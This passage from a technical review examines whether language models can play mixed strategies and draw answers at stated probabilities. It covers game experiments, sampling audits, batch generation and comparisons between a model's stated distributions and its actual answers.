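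Although the totals were even, the sequences of moves also had patterns that an opponent could exploit. In 63 of 126 model runs, the choice of move had a statistically significant dependence on the previous round's result. After a loss, many models switched more than 60% of the time to the move their previous one would have beaten, for example from rock to scissors.

### Games with a lopsided solution

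A mix other than equal shares is a harder test, because the model has to calculate it. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, gave five models a one-time game of matching pennies, in which each player picks heads or tails. The model wins if the choices match and loses if they differ. The stake is $1.50 if the model picked heads and $1.00 if it picked tails. If the model picks heads with probability p, its average winnings are

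1.5p − (1 − p) = 2.5p − 1, if the opponent picks heads

−1.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2.5p, if the opponent picks tails

One expression is always the negative of the other, so the opponent can profit unless both are zero. Both are zero at p = 0.4, so the model should pick heads 40% of the time, less often than tails, even though heads has the larger stake.

The models could work out the correct mix but did not play it. Yang and Zhang also varied the stakes, which moves the correct share of heads above or below 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 almost always picked heads when that share was above 50% and almost always picked tails when it was below. Both did the same when the prompt simply asked for a biased coin. In the 40% game, a player who always picks tails loses $1 per round to an opponent who always picks heads. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 responded less regularly to the stakes, and their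 rates matched neither this all-or-nothing pattern nor the correct mix.

Yang and Zhang then present much the same problem as a business story. The model runs a start-up that must launch either a luxury or an affordable product, while a dominant rival faces the same choice and wants to drive the start-up out. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the two choices match. If it chooses luxury with probability p, it earns 15(1 − p) on average against a luxury rival and 10p against an affordable one. Setting p = 0.6 makes these equal and guarantees an average of $6 million whatever the rival does, whereas a fixed choice guarantees nothing.

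In this story the models were much less likely to look for a mixed strategy and instead tried to predict the rival. Their choices followed no clear pattern as the payoffs changed. In one response, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the $15 million prize makes the affordable product tempting, that the rival will foresee this and block it, and that the start-up should therefore choose luxury. But the rival can follow the same argument and choose luxury too. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, and if the start-up stops after any fixed number of steps, a rival who reasons one step further can exploit its choice.

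In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested current models on a different version of matching pennies, one that economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt used with people in 2001. Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ. Each cell of the table gives Row's prize and then Column's, in dollars. Foster set the multiplier k to 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
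|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 100k, 100 | 100, 200 |
| Row plays Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

In equilibrium, as with the penalty kick, each player mixes so that the other's two options are equally good. Column's prizes do not depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time whatever k is. Column must play Left with probability 1/k to make Row indifferent. A bigger prize for Row should therefore change how often Column plays Left, but not how often Row plays Top.

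Six models played both roles in independent calls, with reasoning switched on and no randomising tool. As Row, they all responded to their own prize. At k = 8 they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of people who did so in the original experiment. (In 42% of its replies as Row at k = 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash named Goeree or Holt in the reply or the summary of its reasoning, so it may have recognised the game.) At k = 2, the models played Top half the time, as they should, but only because Foster varied which action came first in the prompt and they nearly always chose the first one.

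As Column, some models varied their choices under a single prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5 played Left in 19% of replies both at k = 4, where the equilibrium is 25%, and at k = 8, where it is 12.5%. Gemma 4 31B was similar, at 19% and 18%. These rates are fairly close to the targets, but they hardly changed when the target halved, so the models were not controlling them. The other four models ranged from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which never played Left, to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which played it nearly half the time. Nemotron's choice depended mostly on the order of the options.

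Foster also read 68 of the replies in full. All 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen3.8 27B and all 20 from Claude Haiku contained the equilibrium mix, followed by an argument for one action. Gemma's choices as Column varied with the argument it gave. In some replies it chose Right because Right has the larger probability in equilibrium. In others it concluded that both actions earned the same and chose Left because Left gave the two players more in total. In one reply as Row, the model noted that it would flip a coin in equilibrium, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

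Models may hold more information about a game than they write down or use. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes, simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered equilibria and opponents' strategies more accurately than the models' written statements did, but the models used this information unreliably when choosing moves.

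### Guarding servers and sorting gene fragments

In a security task by Gu and colleagues, the prompt makes the calculation unnecessary. A patrol agent must choose one of four servers to inspect, and the prompt says that each should have an equal probability so that an adaptive attacker cannot exploit the agent. The attacker succeeds if it picks a server that the agent does not inspect. Its best plan is to attack the server with the lowest inspection rate, which gives it a success rate of

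1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

With uniform inspection, the attacker's success rate is 75%. Gu and colleagues called each of three Gemini models 1,024 times. The attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did vary its choices. It inspected server C in 70.0% of calls and server B in 29.7%, so nobody could be sure which of the two it would inspect next. But it inspected A in only 0.2% of calls and D in 0.1%, which is about one call in the whole test. The rarest option matters most in a task like this, because an attacker can choose D with little risk of inspection, however unpredictable the agent is between B and C.

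Yang and Zhang also tested a task from genetics that has no opponent. Researchers estimate how active each gene is by counting the short fragments of genetic material, called reads, that match it. Some reads match two similar genes equally well. In the prompt, 1,000 reads clearly belong to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. The model must assign one ambiguous read, and the user wants the final totals to reflect the genes' true activity as closely as possible. Each ambiguous read goes to a separate call, so the model should choose A with 40% probability and B with 60%.

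All five models reached 40% in their reasoning but almost never answered A. When Yang and Zhang changed the counts, the answer switched sharply from B to A as A's share passed one half. If there were 1,000 ambiguous reads, assigning them all to B would leave A with 1,000 reads and B with 2,500, so A's share would fall from 40% to about 29%.

For a single read, though, B is the better guess. Always answering B would be right about 60% of the time, while answering A 40% of the time and B 60% would be right only 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. A model that treats the prompt as a question with one correct answer will therefore choose B. Each of its answers is defensible, and the error appears only in the total. When copies of a model share a job, each can likewise give the best single answer while the group gets the wrong result.

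### Deciding to randomise

In Lingyu Yang's horse-racing game, the software supplies the random choice, so the game tests only whether a model decides to randomise. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and uses each once. In every round both players choose a horse at the same time, and the faster one wins a point. The players split the point if the speeds are equal. If an opponent picks at random from its remaining horses, each of a player's horses is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's, so no order of play does better than any other. Random play by both sides is therefore an equilibrium.

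Yang computed a Bayes factor, a ratio of how well two explanations fit the models' choices. One was that the model usually chose the horse that the software randomly suggested, and the other was that it ignored the suggestion. With seven horses left, choosing the suggested horse multiplies the ratio in favour of following by 4.6, while choosing any other horse multiplies it by 0.4.

The test covered five models from early 2025, and each pair played ten tournaments under each of three prompts. One prompt told the old Chinese story of Tian Ji, who won a horse race by choosing which of his horses to run against each of his rival's. Another gave only the rules, and the third stated that uniformly random play was the equilibrium. The weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the random horse under every prompt. Doubao kept using its fastest horses early, even after losing.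 The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the random horse much more often when the prompt stated the equilibrium and they were playing one another.

This shows that the stronger models would use a source of randomness when told that randomising was right. It is weaker evidence that they could recognise when to randomise without being told. Under the Tian Ji prompt, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium, but in later rounds it suggested that the best strategy might be more complicated. In a small trial, Yang saw a human player move in the opposite direction. The player began with clever schemes, lost repeatedly, and then used prime numbers to make unpredictable choices, after which the results evened out.

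### When is a predictable move reasonable?

Yang's stronger models stopped randomising when they faced the weaker ones. Instead, they deliberately played against the weaker models' habits and won more often. This was sensible, because an equilibrium strategy protects a player from being exploited but does not exploit anyone else. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors at random wins a third of rounds on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

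Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, measured how well models can exploit an opponent in rock-paper-scissors. The models played 300-round games against 15 programs with predictable habits, under conditions matched to an earlier experiment with 411 people. Some programs followed a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one, 90% of the time. A player who discovered the rule could win about 90% of the rounds, far more than by playing uniformly at random. Against these programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. No person or model made headway against the most complex fixed rule.

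Not every model can outguess its opponent. In the experiment by Zheng, Zhou and Wang, the six older models beat one rule-following program by an average of 4.5 rounds but lost to another by 6.4, while people beat both. A model that gives up the protection of random play to outguess its opponent may become predictable itself.

The other common defence of a predictable move is that the game lasts only one round. If the opponent is playing its equilibrium strategy, all the moves in a player's equilibrium mix earn the same on average, so none of them can be a mistake. If the opponent has never seen the player before, it has no past moves to study. The prompts by Yang and Zhang and by Foster both describe a one-time game, and in some of the Gemma replies in Foster's sample, the stated reason for the choice was that both actions earned the same.

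Always making the same move can even be the best strategy if the opponent is predictable. Foster read ten of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies as Column, and in all ten Gemini predicted that Row would go for the large prize and chose Right. This prediction fits Gemini's own play as Row, where it chose Top 98% of the time at k = 8 with the prizes shown above. Against such an opponent, Right wins $200 almost every time, compared with an average of $150 in equilibrium. But if two copies of Gemini played each other, the copy playing Row would nearly always get $100, though it could get $200 by playing Bottom.

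The one-round defence is weaker for a language model than for a person, because other copies of the model may have played the same game many times. An opponent can study their moves, or run the prompt a few hundred times before playing. Foster points out that experience against one AI agent could help an opponent exploit others that use the same model, and that wider use of a model makes its patterns of play more worth learning.

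## How closely do answers follow a stated probability?

A prompt can also state the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to work them out. Yang and Zhang ran the simplest test of this kind in November 2025. Their prompt asked for "1" with probability p and "0" with probability 1 − p. They made 100 independent calls for each value of p and counted the 1s.

If a model followed the request, its share of 1s plotted against p, the requested probability of a "1", would form a straight diagonal line. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plot was close to a step, staying near zero until p reached one half and then jumping to nearly 100%. When the prompt asked for "1" 45% of the time, the model gave it in 2% of calls. Seven other models showed the same step.

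The size of the error depends on the target probability. A model that always gives the likelier answer has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.01 from a 1% target but 0.49 from a 49% target, although its answers are the same in both cases. Averaged evenly over all targets from 0% to 100%, its TV is 0.25.

### Ties and near-ties

When a model is asked to give each of two answers exactly half the time, its own biases determine which it gives more often. Yang and Zhang replaced "1" and "0" with 11 pairs of words, presented each pair in both orders, and asked for each word half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time. Two copies with that bias would choose different words in only about 4% of cases (2 × 0.98 × 0.02). Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "moon" more often than "sun", and "human" much more often than "alien". Qwen 3 mostly chose whichever word came first.

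Yang and Zhang then lowered the requested share of Gemini's preferred words from 50% to 49%. In all 11 pairs, Gemini never chose the preferred word at 49%, even when it came first in the prompt. "Sun", for example, went from almost every answer to none. The requested percentage clearly overrides Gemini's default preferences, but Gemini uses it only to determine which option has the larger share.

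The pattern is less consistent with three options. Yang and Zhang fixed the requested share of "1" at 40%, varied the share of "2" from 0% to 60%, and gave "0" the remainder. A model that always picked the likeliest option would answer "0" while the share of "2" was below 20%, then "1" up to 40%, then "2". All five models in this test answered "1" nearly every time in the middle range, and all but Kimi K2 switched to "2" fairly sharply. But they differed on "0", even when it was the likeliest option. When the request was 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2", the share of "0" answers ranged from 0% in one model to 100% in another. Yang and Zhang suspect a bias against "0", against the option listed last, or both. By contrast, GPT-4o gave the likeliest of three options in 98% of calls when Jang and colleagues asked for a 50/30/20 split.

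The rule "always pick the most likely option" describes models' answers very well when a request gives two options, but only roughly when it gives three. In both cases the answers concentrate on one option, and a small change in the wording or the numbers can change which one.

### Do newer models do better?

Foster repeated the two-option test in November 2026 with six newer models. The task had no opponent or prizes. Each model was asked to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities, with 120 independent calls at each for the three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 480 for the three downloadable ones. The models reasoned before answering and had no randomising tool. The last column of the table shows Qwen3.8 again with reasoning switched off.

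| Requested share of the named letter | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| 25% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 21% |
| 33% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% | 84% | 51% | 70% | 90% | 77% | 66% |
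| 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |

The step remained after a year of progress. Excluding the 50% requests, the six reasoning models chose the less likely letter in 52 of 14,400 replies, while a perfect sampler would have chosen it about 2,500 times. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 51% in the middle row is close to the requested 50% only because it averages two biased rates. The model chose the named letter in 35% of replies when the prompt listed it first and in 67% when the prompt listed it second.

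These are their developers' smaller models. In Wang's magnet test, which also fixed the correct probability, the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra likewise gave the likelier state in every reply, so greater capability does not seem to improve sampling.

Without reasoning (last column), Qwen3.8 did vary its answers with the request, and below one half it came fairly close at several targets. When asked for 10%, it chose the named letter 12% of the time. If ten copies each acted at that rate, exactly one would act 38% of the time, close to the best possible 38.7%. Foster's figures average over 12 versions of the prompt with different letters and orders, so the copies' actual rate would depend on which version they received. Qwen3.8's control was also only partial. When asked for 1%, the rate a hundred copies would need, it chose the named letter in 18% of replies. If a hundred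 copies acted at that rate, there would almost never be exactly one that acted.

Switching reasoning off does not help models in general either. Gemma 4 still chose the likelier letter every time when the probabilities were unequal. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning favoured whichever letter was named in the instruction, choosing it in 56% of replies even when its stated probability was 1%.

### Beyond coins

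In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, the broadest audit of requests like these, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro among the newest, on 15 distributions. These included a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, an even spread between 0 and 1, the normal distribution (the bell curve), and less familiar ones from statistics textbooks. For each, they collected 1,000 draws in independent calls and another 1,000 by batch generation, and counted a p-value above 0.01 as a pass.

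In independent calls, 10 of the 11 models failed the test on every distribution. Llama 4 Scout passed on the 70% coin, the only pass among the 165 combinations of model and distribution. For that coin, the test accepts any share between about 66% and 74% over 1,000 flips.

The failures differed in size, which a pass rate doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's numbers would have to move to match the target. For a coin whose sides are 0 and 1, it equals TV. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS-120B each had a distance of 0.32 on the coin, roughly what a model would get by giving the more likely side every time. DeepSeek V3.2's distance was 0.12 and Kimi K2's was 0.18. Those two models mixed their answers, though at the wrong rate, but the audit's headline figure counts them the same as models that never varied.

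Zhao and colleagues also included stated probabilities in larger writing tasks, again with 1,000 independent calls. In one task, six models had to write medical exam questions with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, so a student who always guessed C would get more than half the questions right. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B.

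In the other task, the model described a person in a coat for an image generator in each call, with set probabilities for gender, ethnicity, height and the coat's colour. Llama 3.3 made the coat green in 96% of descriptions, although the prompt assigned equal probabilities to seven colours. GPT-4o erred differently on ethnicity, spreading its answers over several groups but in the wrong proportions. The prompt specified 57.5% White people, 20% Hispanic and 6.5% Asian, while GPT-4o's descriptions came out at 41.8%, 0% and 33.5%. When an instruction about frequencies is one detail in a longer task, the model apparently follows its own associations with the subject instead.

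Gu and colleagues tested single draws from three distributions: the digits 0 to 9 with equal probability, an even spread between 0 and 1, and the normal distribution. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro failed on all three. The largest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3 Pro on the normal distribution.

Such p-values show only that the samplers are imperfect, but for the digits they can also be used to estimate the size of the bias. The chi-square statistic grows with Σ p(x)², the probability that two copies give the same answer. With the 1,024 draws that Gu and colleagues used, the p-value for Qwen3-32B (about 10⁻²³⁵) implies that two copies would pick the same digit about 21% of the time, compared with 10% for a perfect sampler. For the two Gemini models, whose p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰, the figure is at least 24%. This bias is large, but the models are far from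 always picking the same digit, and two copies that needed different digits would usually get them.

Changing the temperature has little effect in most of these tests. Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2, the highest setting allowed, and the step remained. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemma 3 at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and in independent calls the two models passed in one of 120 combinations. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures as high as 10, but the draws still failed and many answers no longer had the requested format.

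Qwen3.8 without reasoning is again the exception. In Foster's task, its average error fell from 17.6 percentage points at temperature 0.25 to 9.1 at temperature 1, but did not fall further at higher temperatures. In the same test, Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at any usable temperature up to 1.5.

### Many draws in one response

The overall frequencies of a model's draws are closer to the stated probabilities when it writes them in one batch, within a single response, than when each draw comes from an independent call. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions (7%) when it wrote all 1,000 draws in a batch. GPT-4o did best, with six. Pass rates often understate how much closer the draws came to the target distribution. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, DeepSeek V3.2's distance from the target fell from 0.15 in independent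 calls to 0.009 in a batch.

This happens because the model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can compensate for them. Yang and Zhang showed this by asking for two draws per response. The first draw followed the usual step, switching from "0" to "1" at 50%. The second zigzagged. It became "1" nearly every time as the requested share of 1s rose towards 49%, then dropped back to "0" just above 50%. At 49% the first answer is "0", so a second answer of "1" makes half the answers 1s, which is as close to 49% as two answers can get. Just above 50% the first answer is "1", so a second answer of "0" brings the share back to half.

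If a model writing D draws calculates how many 1s the requested probability implies, rounds to the nearest whole number and writes exactly that many, its share of 1s will differ from the request by at most 1/(2D). The average difference over all requests is 1/(4D), which is 25 percentage points for one draw, 12.5 for two, 8.3 for three and 2.5 for ten.

Yang and Zhang's measurements for Gemini 2.5 Pro are close to these figures. They report a score equal to four times the average miss, so dividing by four gives average misses of 12.5 points for two draws, 6.2 for three and 3.5 for ten. Most of the apparent gain in accuracy could therefore come from having more answers to divide up, without the model getting any better at randomizing.

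The totals also vary too little. When asked for ten draws with a 15% chance of "1" on each, a perfect sampler would write exactly one "1" in 35% of responses, none in 20%, and three or more in 18%. Yang and Zhang collected 1,000 such responses from each of five models. Four models wrote exactly one "1" in most responses, and the fifth, Qwen 3, wrote none in 98.8%. Always writing one "1" would give an average of 10%, and always writing none would give 0%, so both patterns fall short of the requested 15%.

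The same thing happens when each draw comes in a separate call but the prompt lists the earlier ones. Foster had the six newer models make ten decisions in a row this way. When the prompt asked for an even split, five of them reached shares between 49% and 55%, but by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's. Fair coin flips would produce that split in about 12 of 48 sequences.

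When the requested probability was one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. A perfect sampler would do so in about 12. The other four models barely used the list when the probabilities were unequal. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, chose the less likely letter 5 times in 960 decisions, where exact sampling would give about 166.

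Gu and colleagues measured the dependence between draws using autocorrelation, the correlation between each draw and the one a fixed number of places earlier. For independent draws, it is close to zero at every distance. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro in several ways for digits from 0 to 9.

When the prompt listed all the earlier draws, the model produced each digit nearly equally often, but the autocorrelation was slightly negative between draws up to about ten apart, so the model tended to avoid digits it had recently used. For example, in one published history, the first ten draws contain every digit exactly once, and so do the next ten. Ten fair draws do this about once in 2,800 tries. According to the summary of its reasoning for the next reply, the model dismissed the list as irrelevant and settled on 1, but it replied with 4, one of the two digits missing from the last ten draws.

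When the prompt gave only the most recent draw, the model mostly alternated between low digits (1 and 2) and 7. The autocorrelation was strong and changed sign at every lag, and the digits no longer appeared about equally often. Seeing the last draw let the model avoid repeating it, but the model needed more of the history to even out how often it used each digit.

In batch generation, some of Gemini's lists repeated the same values every ten draws. Such a list would easily pass a chi-square test, because the test measures only how often each digit appears, not the order. A pass in the audit by Zhao and colleagues therefore shows that a batch had the right totals, but not whether the next draw could be predicted from the last few.

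Compensation also has limits. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 write lists of different lengths, up to 2,000 draws. Accuracy improved with length at first, then declined, and the decline was steady beyond about 1,000 draws. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's draws did not match the shape of a normal distribution even when the model was given full lists of earlier draws.

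### One choice per copy

A copy that makes a single choice is like a model writing the first draw in a list, because it has no earlier draws to compensate for. The first draw follows the stated probability less closely than any other in the list. It followed the step in all five models that Yang and Zhang tested with two draws per response. In Foster's sequences, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 hardly ever chose the less likely letter in the first decision and filled their quotas almost entirely in later ones. Gu and colleagues compared many batches from the same prompt and found that the opening values did not follow the target either. For the normal distribution, every batch began within a very small range.

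A copy of the model could write ten draws and use only the last. Yang and Zhang tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the frequency of the tenth answer was still far from the stated probability. This makes sense if the model is trying to make the ten answers match the stated probability as a set, because the tenth answer then depends on the first nine.

Another possibility is to pick one of the ten draws at random. Yang and Zhang doubt that this would work, because the totals vary so little from one response to the next. Their objection seems too strong for a single choice. If a copy picks one entry from its own list, with each entry equally likely, its chance of getting a "1" is the average share of 1s in such lists, however regular the lists are. A list with exactly one "1" in ten gives a chance of 10%, which is what the ten copies with the crashed server need. But a copy that chooses the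 position itself faces the original problem again, with ten options instead of two. If a program chooses the position, the program supplies the randomness and could have made the decision without the list.

Quota filling would help if someone could take a single list with exactly one "1" and give each copy one entry. But the entries would then serve as labels, making a mixed strategy unnecessary.

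## Does a model that states the right probabilities also act at those rates?

Researchers call a model "calibrated" based on at least three different comparisons. The most common compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Another compares the probability the model states for its own answer with how often it gives that answer in independent calls. A third compares that frequency with the probability the prompt calls for, and this is the one that matters for a mixed strategy. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) study the third comparison and treat the first as a separate line of research.

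A model that is well calibrated against the truth may still be unable to follow a mixed strategy. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a set of questions and B is right for the rest, and the model knows this but can't tell the questions apart. As in the gene-fragment task, the model is more accurate if it always gives the likelier answer. It is then right 70% of the time, compared with 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% if it says A in 70% of calls. In general, when the likelier of two answers has probability p, answering at the matching rate lowers accuracy by (1 − p)(2p − 1). A developer who rewards correct answers therefore rewards the model for always saying A.

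| | Says A in every call | Says A in 70% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when A is right 70% of the time | 70% | 58% |
| Follows a request for 70% A | no | yes |
| Correct prediction of its own answers | A, 100% | A, 70% |

The last two rows can also differ, because a model that ignores the request and always says A can still correctly predict that it will do so.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

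Jang and colleagues compared the two abilities in GPT-4o. They began with seven requests for a single draw, each repeated in 200 independent calls.

| Requested distribution | GPT-4o's answers | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 in every call | 0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | A in every call | 0.30 |
| 5 70%, 4 30% | 5 in every call | 0.30 |
| Three options at 50%, 30%, 20% | likeliest option in 98% of calls | 0.48 |
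| 1 50%, 5 50%, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 in every call | 0.50 |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | likeliest option in every call | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5, 20% each | one number in 94% of calls | 0.74 |

In the fifth row, GPT-4o followed only half of its instruction. It never gave 2, 3 or 4, but it also never gave 5, so it did not produce the even split. A model can obey a ban within a single call because the ban applies to each answer separately, but an even split exists only across many calls.

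In the table's 70/30 row, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. It did the same when Jang and colleagues ran the prompt without probabilities, so the answers in the table could have come from a default preference for A. Only the swap test described earlier, in which exchanging the two probabilities moved every answer from A to B, shows that the model used the probabilities.

They then tried ten prompts on five targets: a fair coin, the 70/30 split, an even spread over 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call, and the last two asked for the whole distribution.

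| Prompt | Mean TV over five targets |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's own measured frequencies | 0.47 |
| Apology from the user for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| Frequencies and target described in the third person | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning about collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws that match the target | 0.50 |
| Four reasoning steps to apply silently | 0.43 |
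| A sampling algorithm to work through | 0.48 |
| List of 20 draws in one response | 0.03 |
| Written probabilities, from which a program draws | 0.03 |

Some of the eight single-draw prompts brought GPT-4o closer to a particular target, but they did not give it control over how often it chose each answer. The silent reasoning steps lowered TV for the fair coin from 0.48 to 0.11, and the warning about collapse lowered it for the 70/30 split from 0.30 to 0.13. The same warning also raised TV for both uneven five-option targets, in one case from 0.60 to 0.78.

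The two successes are less impressive than they look in the table, because both tasks are much easier. The prompt gives or directly implies the target probabilities, so the model does little more than copy them, and a program then supplies the randomness by making the 200 draws. A perfect sampler would average a TV of about 0.04 on these targets, so a score of 0.03 shows no detectable error in the probabilities the model wrote.

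The list of 20 works because the model fills quotas, as models do in other lists they write in one response. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to a single entry, the TV returned to between 0.30 and 0.60 on the four targets they tried. With two entries, the TV on the 70/30 split fell to 0.06. A fixed list of two can't have a TV below 0.20 on that split, because A can only make up none, half or all of the list. GPT-4o's two-entry lists must therefore have varied between calls, although its single answers did not.

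Five models from other families showed the same gap. Their lists of 20 never had a TV above 0.05, but their single draws had a TV above 0.20 in 21 of 25 model-target combinations. GPT-5.4 was the least collapsed, with a TV of 0.13 on the 70/30 split, but it still reached 0.50 on one of the five-option targets.

Copying cannot explain the results of Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025). In *Flipping Against All Odds*, they tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could recognise a coin from its flips. They used Python to simulate 100 flips of each of 11 coins, with probabilities of a "1" spaced evenly from 0 to 1. They paired each set of flips with each probability and asked the model whether the two matched. It rejected most of the wrong pairs. It also occasionally rejected right pairs, because a fair coin can easily land on one side 48 times in 100 and look slightly biased.

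Xiao and colleagues next had the same model generate the flips itself, one per call, and judge them in the same way. It accepted the right pairs much less often than before for every coin except those that always land on one side. Llama could detect that flips like its own did not fit the requested coin, but it still produced them.

The wording of the request also mattered. When the prompt gave only the probability of a "1", Llama's frequencies missed the requested probability by an average of 25 percentage points across 101 targets, which is as bad as always giving the likelier answer. When the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes, the average miss fell to between 12 and 16 points, depending on the wording. The second probability can be worked out from the first, so missing information cannot explain the difference. The best wording varied from model to model.

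### When the model must supply the probabilities

Stating the right probabilities is harder for opinion surveys, because the prompt doesn't contain them. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models how members of a group, such as Democrats or women, had answered multiple-choice questions about politics, values and books. They collected each model's estimate in up to three ways: as written percentages, as 30 simulated answers in one response, and as the next-token probabilities of the answer letters. The table gives the average TV between these estimates and the real answers.

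| Model | Written percentages | 30 answers in one response | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not measured |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Treating every answer as equally likely would give 0.363. All the written percentages beat this, and all the token probabilities do worse. Anyone who judged GPT-4 by its token probabilities would conclude that it knew less than nothing about these groups, when its written percentages were roughly as good as people's. (Crowd workers who guessed at the same kind of question scored 0.250 on two of the three sets of questions, where GPT-4 scored 0.204.)

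Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. The 30-answer strings have between 9% and 44% more error than the written percentages, depending on the model. Some of this may come from having only 30 answers, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would have an average TV of 0.115. Small samples can't explain the error in the token probabilities, because reading them involves no draws.

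Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with GPT-4o and 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, each with a five-point scale. One method, common in simulated surveys, calls the model 100 times per question, each time casting it as a respondent of a given race, sex, age, education, income and party, and tallies the answers. The average TV between these tallies and the real survey results was 0.46. The other method asks the model once, without assigning it a persona, what percentage of people chose each answer. Its average TV was 0.22.

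The simulated respondents were also rigid. Jang and colleagues made 50 calls for each of 100 combinations of respondent and question, and 57 combinations returned the same answer every time. People who share the same six demographic facts still disagree, so the answers should vary if each call is supposed to stand for a different person who fits the description. If all 50 calls stand for the same person, the repetition is not necessarily an error, since a real person might also give the same answer 50 times.

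Two other explanations for the gap fit the results poorly. Replacing the 100 invented respondents with the profiles of actual respondents left the TV at 0.48, so a mismatch between the invented respondents and the people who took the survey does not seem to explain the gap. The gap is also not limited to topics that GPT-4o knows well. On the 25 questions that it described worst, its written percentages had a TV of 0.34 and its simulated respondents 0.49. A TV of 0.22 is still a large error, so GPT-4o has only a rough idea of public opinion in these surveys, and much of it is missing from its separate answers.

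*BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for behavioural science, finds the same ordering on nine tasks for most general-purpose models. The exceptions are models built to predict human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, had the second-best results when the researchers sampled its answers but the worst when they asked it to write out the distribution, so being good at one task evidently doesn't make a model good at the other.

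### Naming, writing out and drawing

A prompt can also describe a distribution by a formula or a process. Arabi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, descriptions such as a series of independent trials, each with a 0.551 chance of success, that ends at the first success. The model had to name the distribution of the number of trials and give its parameter, in this case "geometric, p = 0.551". It answered 90% to 100% of such questions correctly for five of six common families of distributions.

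To name the distribution, the model only has to recognise the process and copy a number from the prompt. To write out the probabilities, it also has to use the formula. A geometric distribution gives the number k the probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, so with p = 0.551 the first three values are 0.551, 0.247 and 0.111. To draw from the distribution, the model would have to answer "1" in 55.1% of calls, "2" in 24.7%, and so on.

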